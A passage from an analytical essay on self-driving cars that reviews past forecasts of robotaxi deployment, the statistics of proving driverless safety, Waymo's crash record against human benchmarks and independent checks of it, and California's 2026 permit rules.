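Waymo's plan is hard to judge as a forecast because "up to 20,000" was only a maximum. Two months later the company announced a second order, for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles in total, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

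Independent analysts were also far too optimistic. In 2016 the research company IHS Automotive forecast that the world would buy nearly 600,000 autonomous vehicles in 2025. At the end of that year the world had well under 10,000 driverless taxis, and hardly anyone had bought a car that let the driver look away from the road. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, if regulators approved them by about 2020. Its co-founder Tony Seba had been one of the few people to expect solar power's rapid growth, but he was badly wrong about self-driving cars. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). At a little over four miles each, those rides amount to about 0.002% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

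### Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was one of the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He also tracks about 20 forecasts by other people, mostly executives, which he collected in March 2017. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, found that 12 of these had missed their dates. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found that 18 had reached their dates and that none had come true, even late.

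That total depends partly on Brooks's definition of driverless, which excludes taxis that remote staff can help, such as Waymo's. The definition also affects how well his own predictions did, because most of them say that something will not happen before a given year.

| What Brooks expected in 2018 | No earlier than | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
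| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 or 2022 (his scorecards give both) | right | right, unless the suburbs of Phoenix count |
| Such services in 10 major cities | 2025 | right | right: February 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | right so far | right so far |
| A service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | right so far | wrong by about eight years |

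Brooks accepts that by the start of 2025 Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the service in the last row. He argues that it isn't what companies had promised, because people still help the cars. But *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction, so services like Waymo's now count. If he applied the relaxed definition throughout, he would have to mark the San Francisco prediction wrong.

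In the same post, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. But Waymo reached ten in February, and Hong counts 15 at the end of October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. Waymo lists 15 more cities as next. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

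Predictions of this form can be wrong in only one direction. If driverless taxis had never arrived anywhere, every row of the table would be marked "right".

### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. He lost, because only Phoenix came close to meeting the terms by the deadline.

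Looking back, Christiano thought that 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36 here for a 60% forecast, 0.12 for 35% and 0.01 for 10%. The lowest forecast always scores best when an event doesn't happen. But Cruise's expansion gives some support to Christiano's view that the outcome was open. In the summer of 2023 the company was serving or preparing to serve about eight cities, though mostly for people on waiting lists. It stopped service everywhere that autumn, after losing its Californian permit because of an accident.

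Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than an outsider would guess from test results. He also decided to give more weight to sceptical experts, who may know about obstacles that they find hard to explain. But he rejected the claim that everyone was wildly optimistic. Most people he spoke to in technology thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Investors could reasonably fund the companies at much lower odds because the potential returns were so large. If his sample was typical, people in the field were less optimistic than the public record of forecasts suggests.

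Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Associated Press, 2026). That was two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline. He had allowed a little over seven years, and the task took almost ten, about a third longer. A stricter judge would add some months, because riders in the four new cities at first needed an invitation, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).

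When he lost, Christiano made a new forecast. He expected that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest cities in about two and a half years, which meant January 2026. This time he was off by about a month. (Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo serves it as part of the Bay Area.)

### What misled the forecasters

Successful demonstrations made the technology look closer to ready than it was. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. The first public driverless service opened 25 years later. A successful trip is weak evidence that a car is ready, because the failures that keep it off the road are too rare to show up on most trips. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles on average, it will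 complete a 15-mile demonstration without one about 86% of the time.

By 2025 some people had learned to discount demonstrations of self-driving cars. That June a Tesla drove itself from the factory near Austin to its buyer, about half an hour away. Tesla's taxi service in Austin was open only to invited riders, and bettors on a prediction market put the chance of it opening to everyone in July at less than one in three, according to Fortune (2025).

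Forecasters who wanted firmer evidence than demonstrations often used disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over from the car or the system hands back control. California requires companies to report them. Google's cars averaged one every 1,244 miles in 2015 and one every 5,128 miles in 2016. A forecaster who assumed the same fourfold improvement every year would have expected well over a million miles between disengagements by 2020, but Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, reported about 30,000. In 2021 the figure fell to about 8,000, probably because the company was testing more on the difficult streets of San Francisco.

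Miles per disengagement also ranks companies badly. Cruise reported about 96,000 in 2022 and Waymo about 17,000, but Cruise lost its permit the next year. In 2024 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had about 28,000 and Waymo about 10,000, according to a comment in calvinfo's discussion thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. Yet Waymo was far ahead in carrying passengers. Companies choose which roads to test on, and a cautious safety driver takes over more often than a bold one. The reports also leave out commercial driverless trips, so a company's most reliable driving may not appear in them.

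Companies had financial reasons to give early dates. Musk promised a million robotaxis at an event for investors, and less than two weeks later Tesla set out to raise about $2 billion. The investment company SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise six months after General Motors had set its 2019 date. In the same year, *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* (Efrati, 2018) reported that Cruise's test cars were still repeatedly involved in accidents and near-accidents, and that a person with direct knowledge of the technology thought wide use in major cities was probably a decade away, which was a better forecast than the one the company gave investors.

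Financial incentives don't explain every error. Christiano bet his own money on the optimistic side and had no product to promote. And when funding became scarce, many observers became too pessimistic. In 2020 Uber paid another company $400 million in cash to take over its self-driving division. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described an industry that no longer had a clear direction. In December 2023 the transport writer Christian Wolmar argued that most of the industry was going backwards, according to a summary of his article in Naked Capitalism (2023). Five months later Waymo was providing 50,000 rides a week, and within another two years it was providing 500,000.

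Forecasts also became harder to score because the meaning of "self-driving" changed. Brooks recalls that people once pictured owning a car that would take them anywhere without human help. The term now mostly means a taxi that covers part of a city and can get advice from remote staff. In 2021 he suggested that reporters ask any company announcing a driverless service whether an employee rides in the car or follows in a second one, how many vehicles each remote worker watches, and which streets, hours and weather the service excludes. Forecasters could have specified these details in advance, but few did. Of the forecasts in the first table, only Ford's named an SAE level.

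### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, attributes the long delay to the work needed to add each "nine" of reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In an October 2025 interview, he said that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, and that a good demonstration needs only the first. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

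If each nine takes T years, the failure rate after t years is

p(t) = 10^(−t/T).

This has the same form as Moore's law. With T at two years, failures would fall by 68% a year, far faster than solar panel prices have fallen over any long period. Under Karpathy's rule, a product can improve very quickly and still arrive late, because it needs so much improvement. Suppose a car goes from 90% to 99% reliability in two years, and the service needs 99.9999%. The remaining four nines will take another eight years, though an observer might think that only 1% of the job is left.

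Equal work for each nine is a fairly hopeful assumption. Suppose the second most common difficult situation occurs a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Engineers who deal with these situations one at a time, starting with the most common, have to solve 6 to remove 90% of failures, 61 to remove 99% and 608 to remove 99.9%. Each nine takes about ten times as much work as the last. To keep the work for each nine constant, engineers need improvements that handle many rare situations at once, which they hope to get by training on more driving data.

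Brooks describes one such situation, which happened outside his San Francisco house in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. It eventually turned round, probably after a remote worker directed it. Many situations like this occur in a city, though few cars will meet this exact one.

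Waymo's record fits Karpathy's rule only loosely. Its miles per disengagement grew 24-fold between 2015 and 2020, which is about 1.4 nines, or one nine every three and a half years. But most of that gain came in the first and last years of the period, and the figure then fell. Nobody outside the company has a consistent measure over the whole period.

Waymo had a public service only in the Phoenix area at the end of 2021, in five cities at the end of 2025, and in 15 cities ten months later. Its expansion could hardly have sped up like this if it had needed to gain each nine of reliability again in every city. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes removing the human driver in a new city as having "become routine". This suggests that most of the reliability gained in one city carries over to the next, which is consistent with Karpathy's rule because the rule is about reliability,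 not places.

Self-driving cars may still need to become more reliable to handle harder conditions. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them at the end of July, but they stopped again in November. In September it began service in Denver, its first city with regular heavy snow.

Counting nines also works best when failures are independent, but sometimes many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. But so many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time that responses were delayed, and some cars blocked the road.

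### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew very quickly until the spring of 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026) and Sacra, an investment research site.

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | about 450,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

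In February 2026 Waymo said it was on track for over one million rides a week by the end of the year. It will almost certainly miss this target. The best recent data, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April, partly because ridership fell over the summer while the freeways were closed to Waymo.

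California had about 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 vehicles at the start of September, according to fleet figures that Herger reproduces. If cars in other states were just as busy, Waymo was providing about 640,000 rides a week nationwide. The true number is probably lower, since most of the other services are newer. Even at 640,000, growth since March would have slowed to doubling about every year and a half, and at that pace Waymo would reach a million rides a week in the second half of 2027. Herger guesses 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, but he starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, nearly as many as the regulator counted in all of California.

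Waymo's fleet targets are just as ambitious. The company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach that, it would have to double its October fleet in about ten weeks.

Tesla's robotaxi service has grown more slowly than Musk announced. In October 2025 he said the Austin service would have 500 cars by the end of the year. A month later he said the fleet would double, which according to Brooks meant about 60 cars. He also wanted to open in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but Tesla opened in none of them. Tesla has since reached eight cities, but its Houston service covers only about 250 square miles, roughly the area Waymo added across five of its existing services in a single week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

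Zoox carries riders in a vehicle with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026, the rides were free and riders had to apply. In mid-2026, Brooks still described Zoox's San Francisco service as not really open to the public.

Outside the United States, the largest services are in China. Baidu, the search company, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, which Waymo had reached six months earlier. At the time, Baidu's rival Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

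Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Urmson now runs Aurora, which planned to launch them in late 2023 but started running them, between Dallas and Houston, in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. By October 2025 Aurora's trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a human driving, roughly what one long-distance trucker drives in a year.

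### Early or wrong?

Optimists can argue that the forecasts were only too early, because Waymo's rides doubled about every seven months between May 2024 and March 2026, and growth that fast soon makes up for a late start. This is a fair defence of Christiano, whose forecast of ten cities came true less than three years late. It may also prove fair for Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars, which DiMauro reports the company now expects to reach by the end of 2027, about five years after the original date. But the plan also assumed 50 trips per car per day, and today's cars make about 24, even on the generous estimate of 640,000 rides a week.

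Zimmer's forecast was much further off. Lyft provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024. If driverless rides in the United States keep growing by 50% a year, as they recently have in California, they will reach half that number around the end of 2032, eleven years after his deadline. Waymo could reach that level sooner if its fleet grows as planned.

Being early was also expensive. General Motors and Ford were both right that driverless taxi services would exist, but neither has one now, and General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. People still can't buy the car that many imagined in 2016, one that would take them anywhere while they slept.

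## Proving that a self-driving car is safe enough

A buyer of solar panels can check most aspects of quality by testing a sample. If 300 random panels from a large shipment have no faults, the share of faulty panels in the shipment is probably below 1%, because at 1% a sample that size would be free of faults only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Even if 1% are faulty, the solar farm loses only about 1% of its output. Slow ageing takes longer to test for, but a panel that ages badly also just produces less electricity.

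A company that wants to take the driver out of a car needs the same kind of evidence about a far rarer and worse failure. In 2013, about 32,700 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile. It will complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n, which is very nearly e^(−Fn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

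n ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ F.

At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is about 3. For panels with a 1% fault rate, the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300 panels. For the death rate from human driving, it gives 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

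The 95% means that a car with the human death rate would fail the test 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that a car that passes is safe. Safer cars often fail too. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles. A company can therefore learn a lot about injuries long before it can learn much about deaths.

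Passing the test shows only that the death rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate itself, a company has to count deaths, and small counts vary widely by chance. If it counts x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover in about 400 years. Cars with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles for the same precision.

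Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "just silly" and asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, 250 days a year, the same amount of driving would take 14 years. Waymo's cars already drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But larger fleets don't answer Kalra and Paddock's point that a company can't collect this much evidence before it puts the cars into use, because a fleet of that size is already a deployment.

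### Hazards nobody has met yet

Serious failures are rare partly because they come from a long tail of unusual situations. A small model shows why this slows progress. Suppose a new car can't handle three groups of hazards, engineers permanently fix each type of hazard the first time a car meets it, and a fix for one type never helps with another. If a type occurs at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that no car has met it after n miles is e^(−λn).

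| Hazards | Number of types | Each type occurs once in | Failures per million miles at the start | After 1 million miles | After 100 million miles | After 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncommon | 1,000 | 10 million miles | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 100,000 | 10 billion miles | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| All | 101,010 | | 1,110 | 100 | 9.9 | 3.7 |

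Engineers remove 91% of failures in the first million miles. They need another 99 million miles to remove 90% of what is left, and in the next 9.9 billion miles they remove only 63% of the remainder. Rare hazards cause 1% of failures at the start and almost all of them after 100 million miles. By then the engineers have seen only about 1% of the types of rare hazard, so almost every new failure comes from a type they have not seen before.

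Training on more driving data might fix many rare hazards at once, but rare events also make training harder. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns by averaging small adjustments computed from many examples. Ordinary driving adds random noise to this average but almost no useful information about safety. Suppose one example in a million is critical for safety and the noise is equally strong in all examples. Liu and Feng prove that the average over all the data then has at least a million times the variance of an average that leaves out the ordinary examples. A developer would need about a million times as much driving data to make up for the noise.

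The obvious remedy is to train only on critical events, but developers have to find them first. The training data must include near misses, in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even a recording of a crash is mostly ordinary driving until the last few seconds.

A network that predicts what other drivers will do has the same problem. The car drives too cautiously if the network overestimates how often they swerve, and dangerously if it underestimates this.

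Liu and Feng judged that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers. Waymo's later record suggests that developers can overcome much of this difficulty.

### Old miles and new software

The zero-failure formula assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers keep changing the software, and each change may introduce a fault that earlier testing could not have revealed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the test miles supporting a claim be driven with the software version the claim covers. If Waymo applied this rule strictly and released a new version every month, each version would collect about 17 million miles, or 6% of the 275 million required.

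A new city raises a similar problem, because its junctions, weather and driving habits are different and it may contain hazards that the old cities did not. Local evidence can build up slowly. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none, so the Atlanta data prove very little about serious crashes. The data were already sufficient, though, to show fewer injuries overall and fewer crashes that set off an airbag than with human drivers.

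### Simulators, test tracks and safety cases

Simulators can make rare events common. Suppose the car ahead brakes dangerously hard in one encounter out of a million, and the automated car then crashes 5% of the time. Its true crash rate is 5 in 100 million encounters, so an ordinary simulation would need 2 billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the programmers make the hard braking happen in one encounter out of ten, they need only 20,000. They then count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash, because they made the braking 100,000 times too common. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

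The estimated crash rate depends on how often hard braking is assumed to happen. If it happens once in 100,000 encounters rather than once in a million, the true crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate. Programmers also can't oversample a hazard they haven't thought of. And importance sampling becomes much less precise as a scene gets more complicated. Liu and Feng note that most such tests therefore cover short scenes with only a few other road users.

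Test tracks use real cars and real physics, but every run takes time. 300 runs without a failure would show that a car fails a particular test less than 1% of the time, by the zero-failure formula. Doing this for the thousand uncommon hazards in the table would take 300,000 runs, and the engineers would need to know what the hazards were. Kalra and Paddock contrast this with curtain airbags, which a laboratory can test thoroughly because the conditions in which they must work are easy to define.

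A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo prepares one before it lets a new configuration drive without a human. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes several standards that guide this kind of work. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers situations in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, and UL 4600 sets out how to organize the evidence.

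A safety case can draw on evidence that doesn't depend on miles driven. For example, many automated cars have a separate monitor that can stop the car. The monitor may be simple enough for engineers to check with conventional methods, which don't work well on neural networks. But a safety case still depends on its authors, who usually work for the company, to think of the hazards and judge how much each piece of evidence is worth.

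Poor records can also mislead assessors. A monitor can make two kinds of mistake: stopping the car when there is no danger, or missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log records the monitor's mistakes but not which kind they were, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may become dangerously overconfident.

### Adding other evidence to the miles

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents. But in an email that Jones quotes, he writes that nobody would develop a car that way, because developers take many precautions before the car reaches a road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, calculates how much the evidence from these precautions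 is worth.

They assume that an assessor believes with probability θ that the car has reached its design target, a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p. The assessor assumes the worst about the remaining probability, which is that the car is only just more dangerous than human drivers. Such a car is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

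θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

If an assessor starts out 90% confident (θ = 90%), the confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles. Starting at 90% reduces the miles needed because 90% is already close to 95%. Much of the proof must therefore come from whatever justifies the 90% rather than from driving, and assessors may disagree about that justification. The method also loses its advantage once people have died. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, an assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles, while the classical method that RAND used needs about 5 billion.

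Zhao and colleagues extend the calculation to new cities and software. Suppose a company's cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to show that they are as safe as human drivers in another city.

| Assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

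The same figures apply to an old and a new version of the software. The mileage in the last row is higher than the 69 million needed in the first city because the assessor starts with a weaker belief. The assessor began in the first city with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, but begins in the second with only 80% confidence in a comparison with the first. Miles from the old city or version are therefore very useful if there is strong reason to think that the new one is no worse, but a modest doubt removes most of their value.

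A company can also start with a few cars, which can't do much harm in total, and use each period of safe driving to justify a slightly larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this policy, called confidence bootstrapping. Expanding gradually limits the danger, but other road users still take part in the test without having agreed to it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most evidence from driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers took the company's crashes from reports required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. They compared these with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, leaving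 out freeways and non-passenger vehicles.

The researchers made several adjustments to make the comparison fairer. Waymo drives mostly in busy districts, where people also crash more often, so they gave those districts more weight in the human figures. They raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. They also counted the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo.

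The cars had significantly fewer crashes in all three categories that the study examined: injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. The largest reduction was at junctions, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

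| Crashes that caused | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

These figures include every crash in which another road user or object touched the Waymo, whoever was at fault. Rear-end collisions fell the least, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

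Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap is much too large to be luck. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The total pools many versions of the software, so it might hide a recent decline. It doesn't seem to. Waymo's totals up to March also imply about three serious crashes, so there were apparently none in the roughly 50 million miles between March and June, when human drivers would have had about eight. (Waymo needs police reports to classify these crashes, and some recent reports may still be missing.)

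### Who else has checked

Until recently, almost all of this analysis came from Waymo. A defender of the company, quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, conceded that outside researchers would be more credible but said no one else had taken on the work.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes involving automated cars from several companies in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the written descriptions of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Per mile, they had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

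The IIHS results vary by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small. These results differ from Waymo's own partly because the two use different human benchmarks. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimates 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's figure is probably closer to the human crash rate on the streets its cars use, but the exact percentages depend heavily on such choices. Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark.

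Insurance claims are further evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from having newer vehicles.

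All these studies rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. Its results agree with those of Waymo's study, but this method can't show how often the cars crash.

### Objections

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) concludes that we don't know, which is right for automated cars in general. Other companies publish few or no figures for their mileage, and *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing their claims.

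Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe its competitors are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed much more often. Each company had driven at most about a million miles.

Another objection is that self-driving cars are compared with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, would prefer to compare them with a "careful and competent" driver, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. Waymo does use a model of a sober driver who always watches the road, but only in simulated conflicts, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The average driver is the right comparison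 for predicting what happens if Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, but too low a standard for a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional.

Waymo's cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars in their sample had no occupants. This lowers the injury rate, but it can't explain most of the difference, because airbags inflate in empty cars too, and crashes that inflated an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

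Reading crash descriptions one by one becomes impractical as fleets grow, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) warns that current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage.

### Deaths

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's test, but this doesn't mean that they have passed it. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison, with 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes by June 2026.

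Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so it can have had at most about three fatal crashes. Three would be weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, since cars as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence would be strong if Waymo had no fatal crashes, because such cars would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of that.

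Counting deaths regardless of fault can also make a self-driving car seem less safe than it is. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Such a count would include his death. One death instead of none raises the distance needed to beat Kalra and Paddock's benchmark from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

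In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives "hype". He calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years of driving without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo was then providing about 50,000 rides a week, and at today's mileage it would cover that distance in less than a year and a half. As Koopman also pointed out, the calculation still assumes that no software update ever adds a new defect.

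The best reason to expect fewer deaths is the fall in serious injuries. Roughly one in ten serious-injury crashes among human drivers is fatal. At that rate, Waymo's three serious crashes would include 0.3 fatal ones, compared with the six expected. Waymo's cars also don't speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

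But these simulations cover only crashes that people have had, and software may fail in ways that people don't. It can also fail in many cars at once, since a faulty update could reach thousands of them in the same week. A low rate of ordinary crashes is weak evidence against a rare fault of this kind.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. Crashes at freeway speed are more likely to kill, so the record on city streets doesn't show whether the cars are safe on the freeways that California barred them from in November 2026.

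## Permits, recalls and liability

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which barred Waymo from the state's freeways, also issues licences to human drivers. In the United States, each state decides who may drive on its roads, and many have extended this power to cars that drive themselves. The federal government regulates the vehicle through NHTSA, its road safety agency, which writes standards for parts such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and no federal official has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. If a vehicle has a dangerous defect, NHTSA can order a recall, though manufacturers usually start one themselves.

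Many of the federal standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel may therefore need an exemption, which federal law has long limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with no driver's seat. It never received the exemption, and in 2024 it shelved the vehicle, partly because of uncertainty about the rules. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars.

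### California's permit ladder

California revised its rules in April 2026. A company that wants to sell driverless rides there now goes through four steps. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the first three.

1. The DMV lets the company test its cars with a safety driver.
2. After 50,000 miles, the company can apply to test without a driver.
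3. After another 50,000 miles, it can apply for a deployment permit, which opens the cars to the public. It must also submit a safety case.
4. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. It reviews a plan for their safety, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and what staff do if someone threatens them.

Few companies get past the first step. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit for the first step and six had received one for the second, according to the California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

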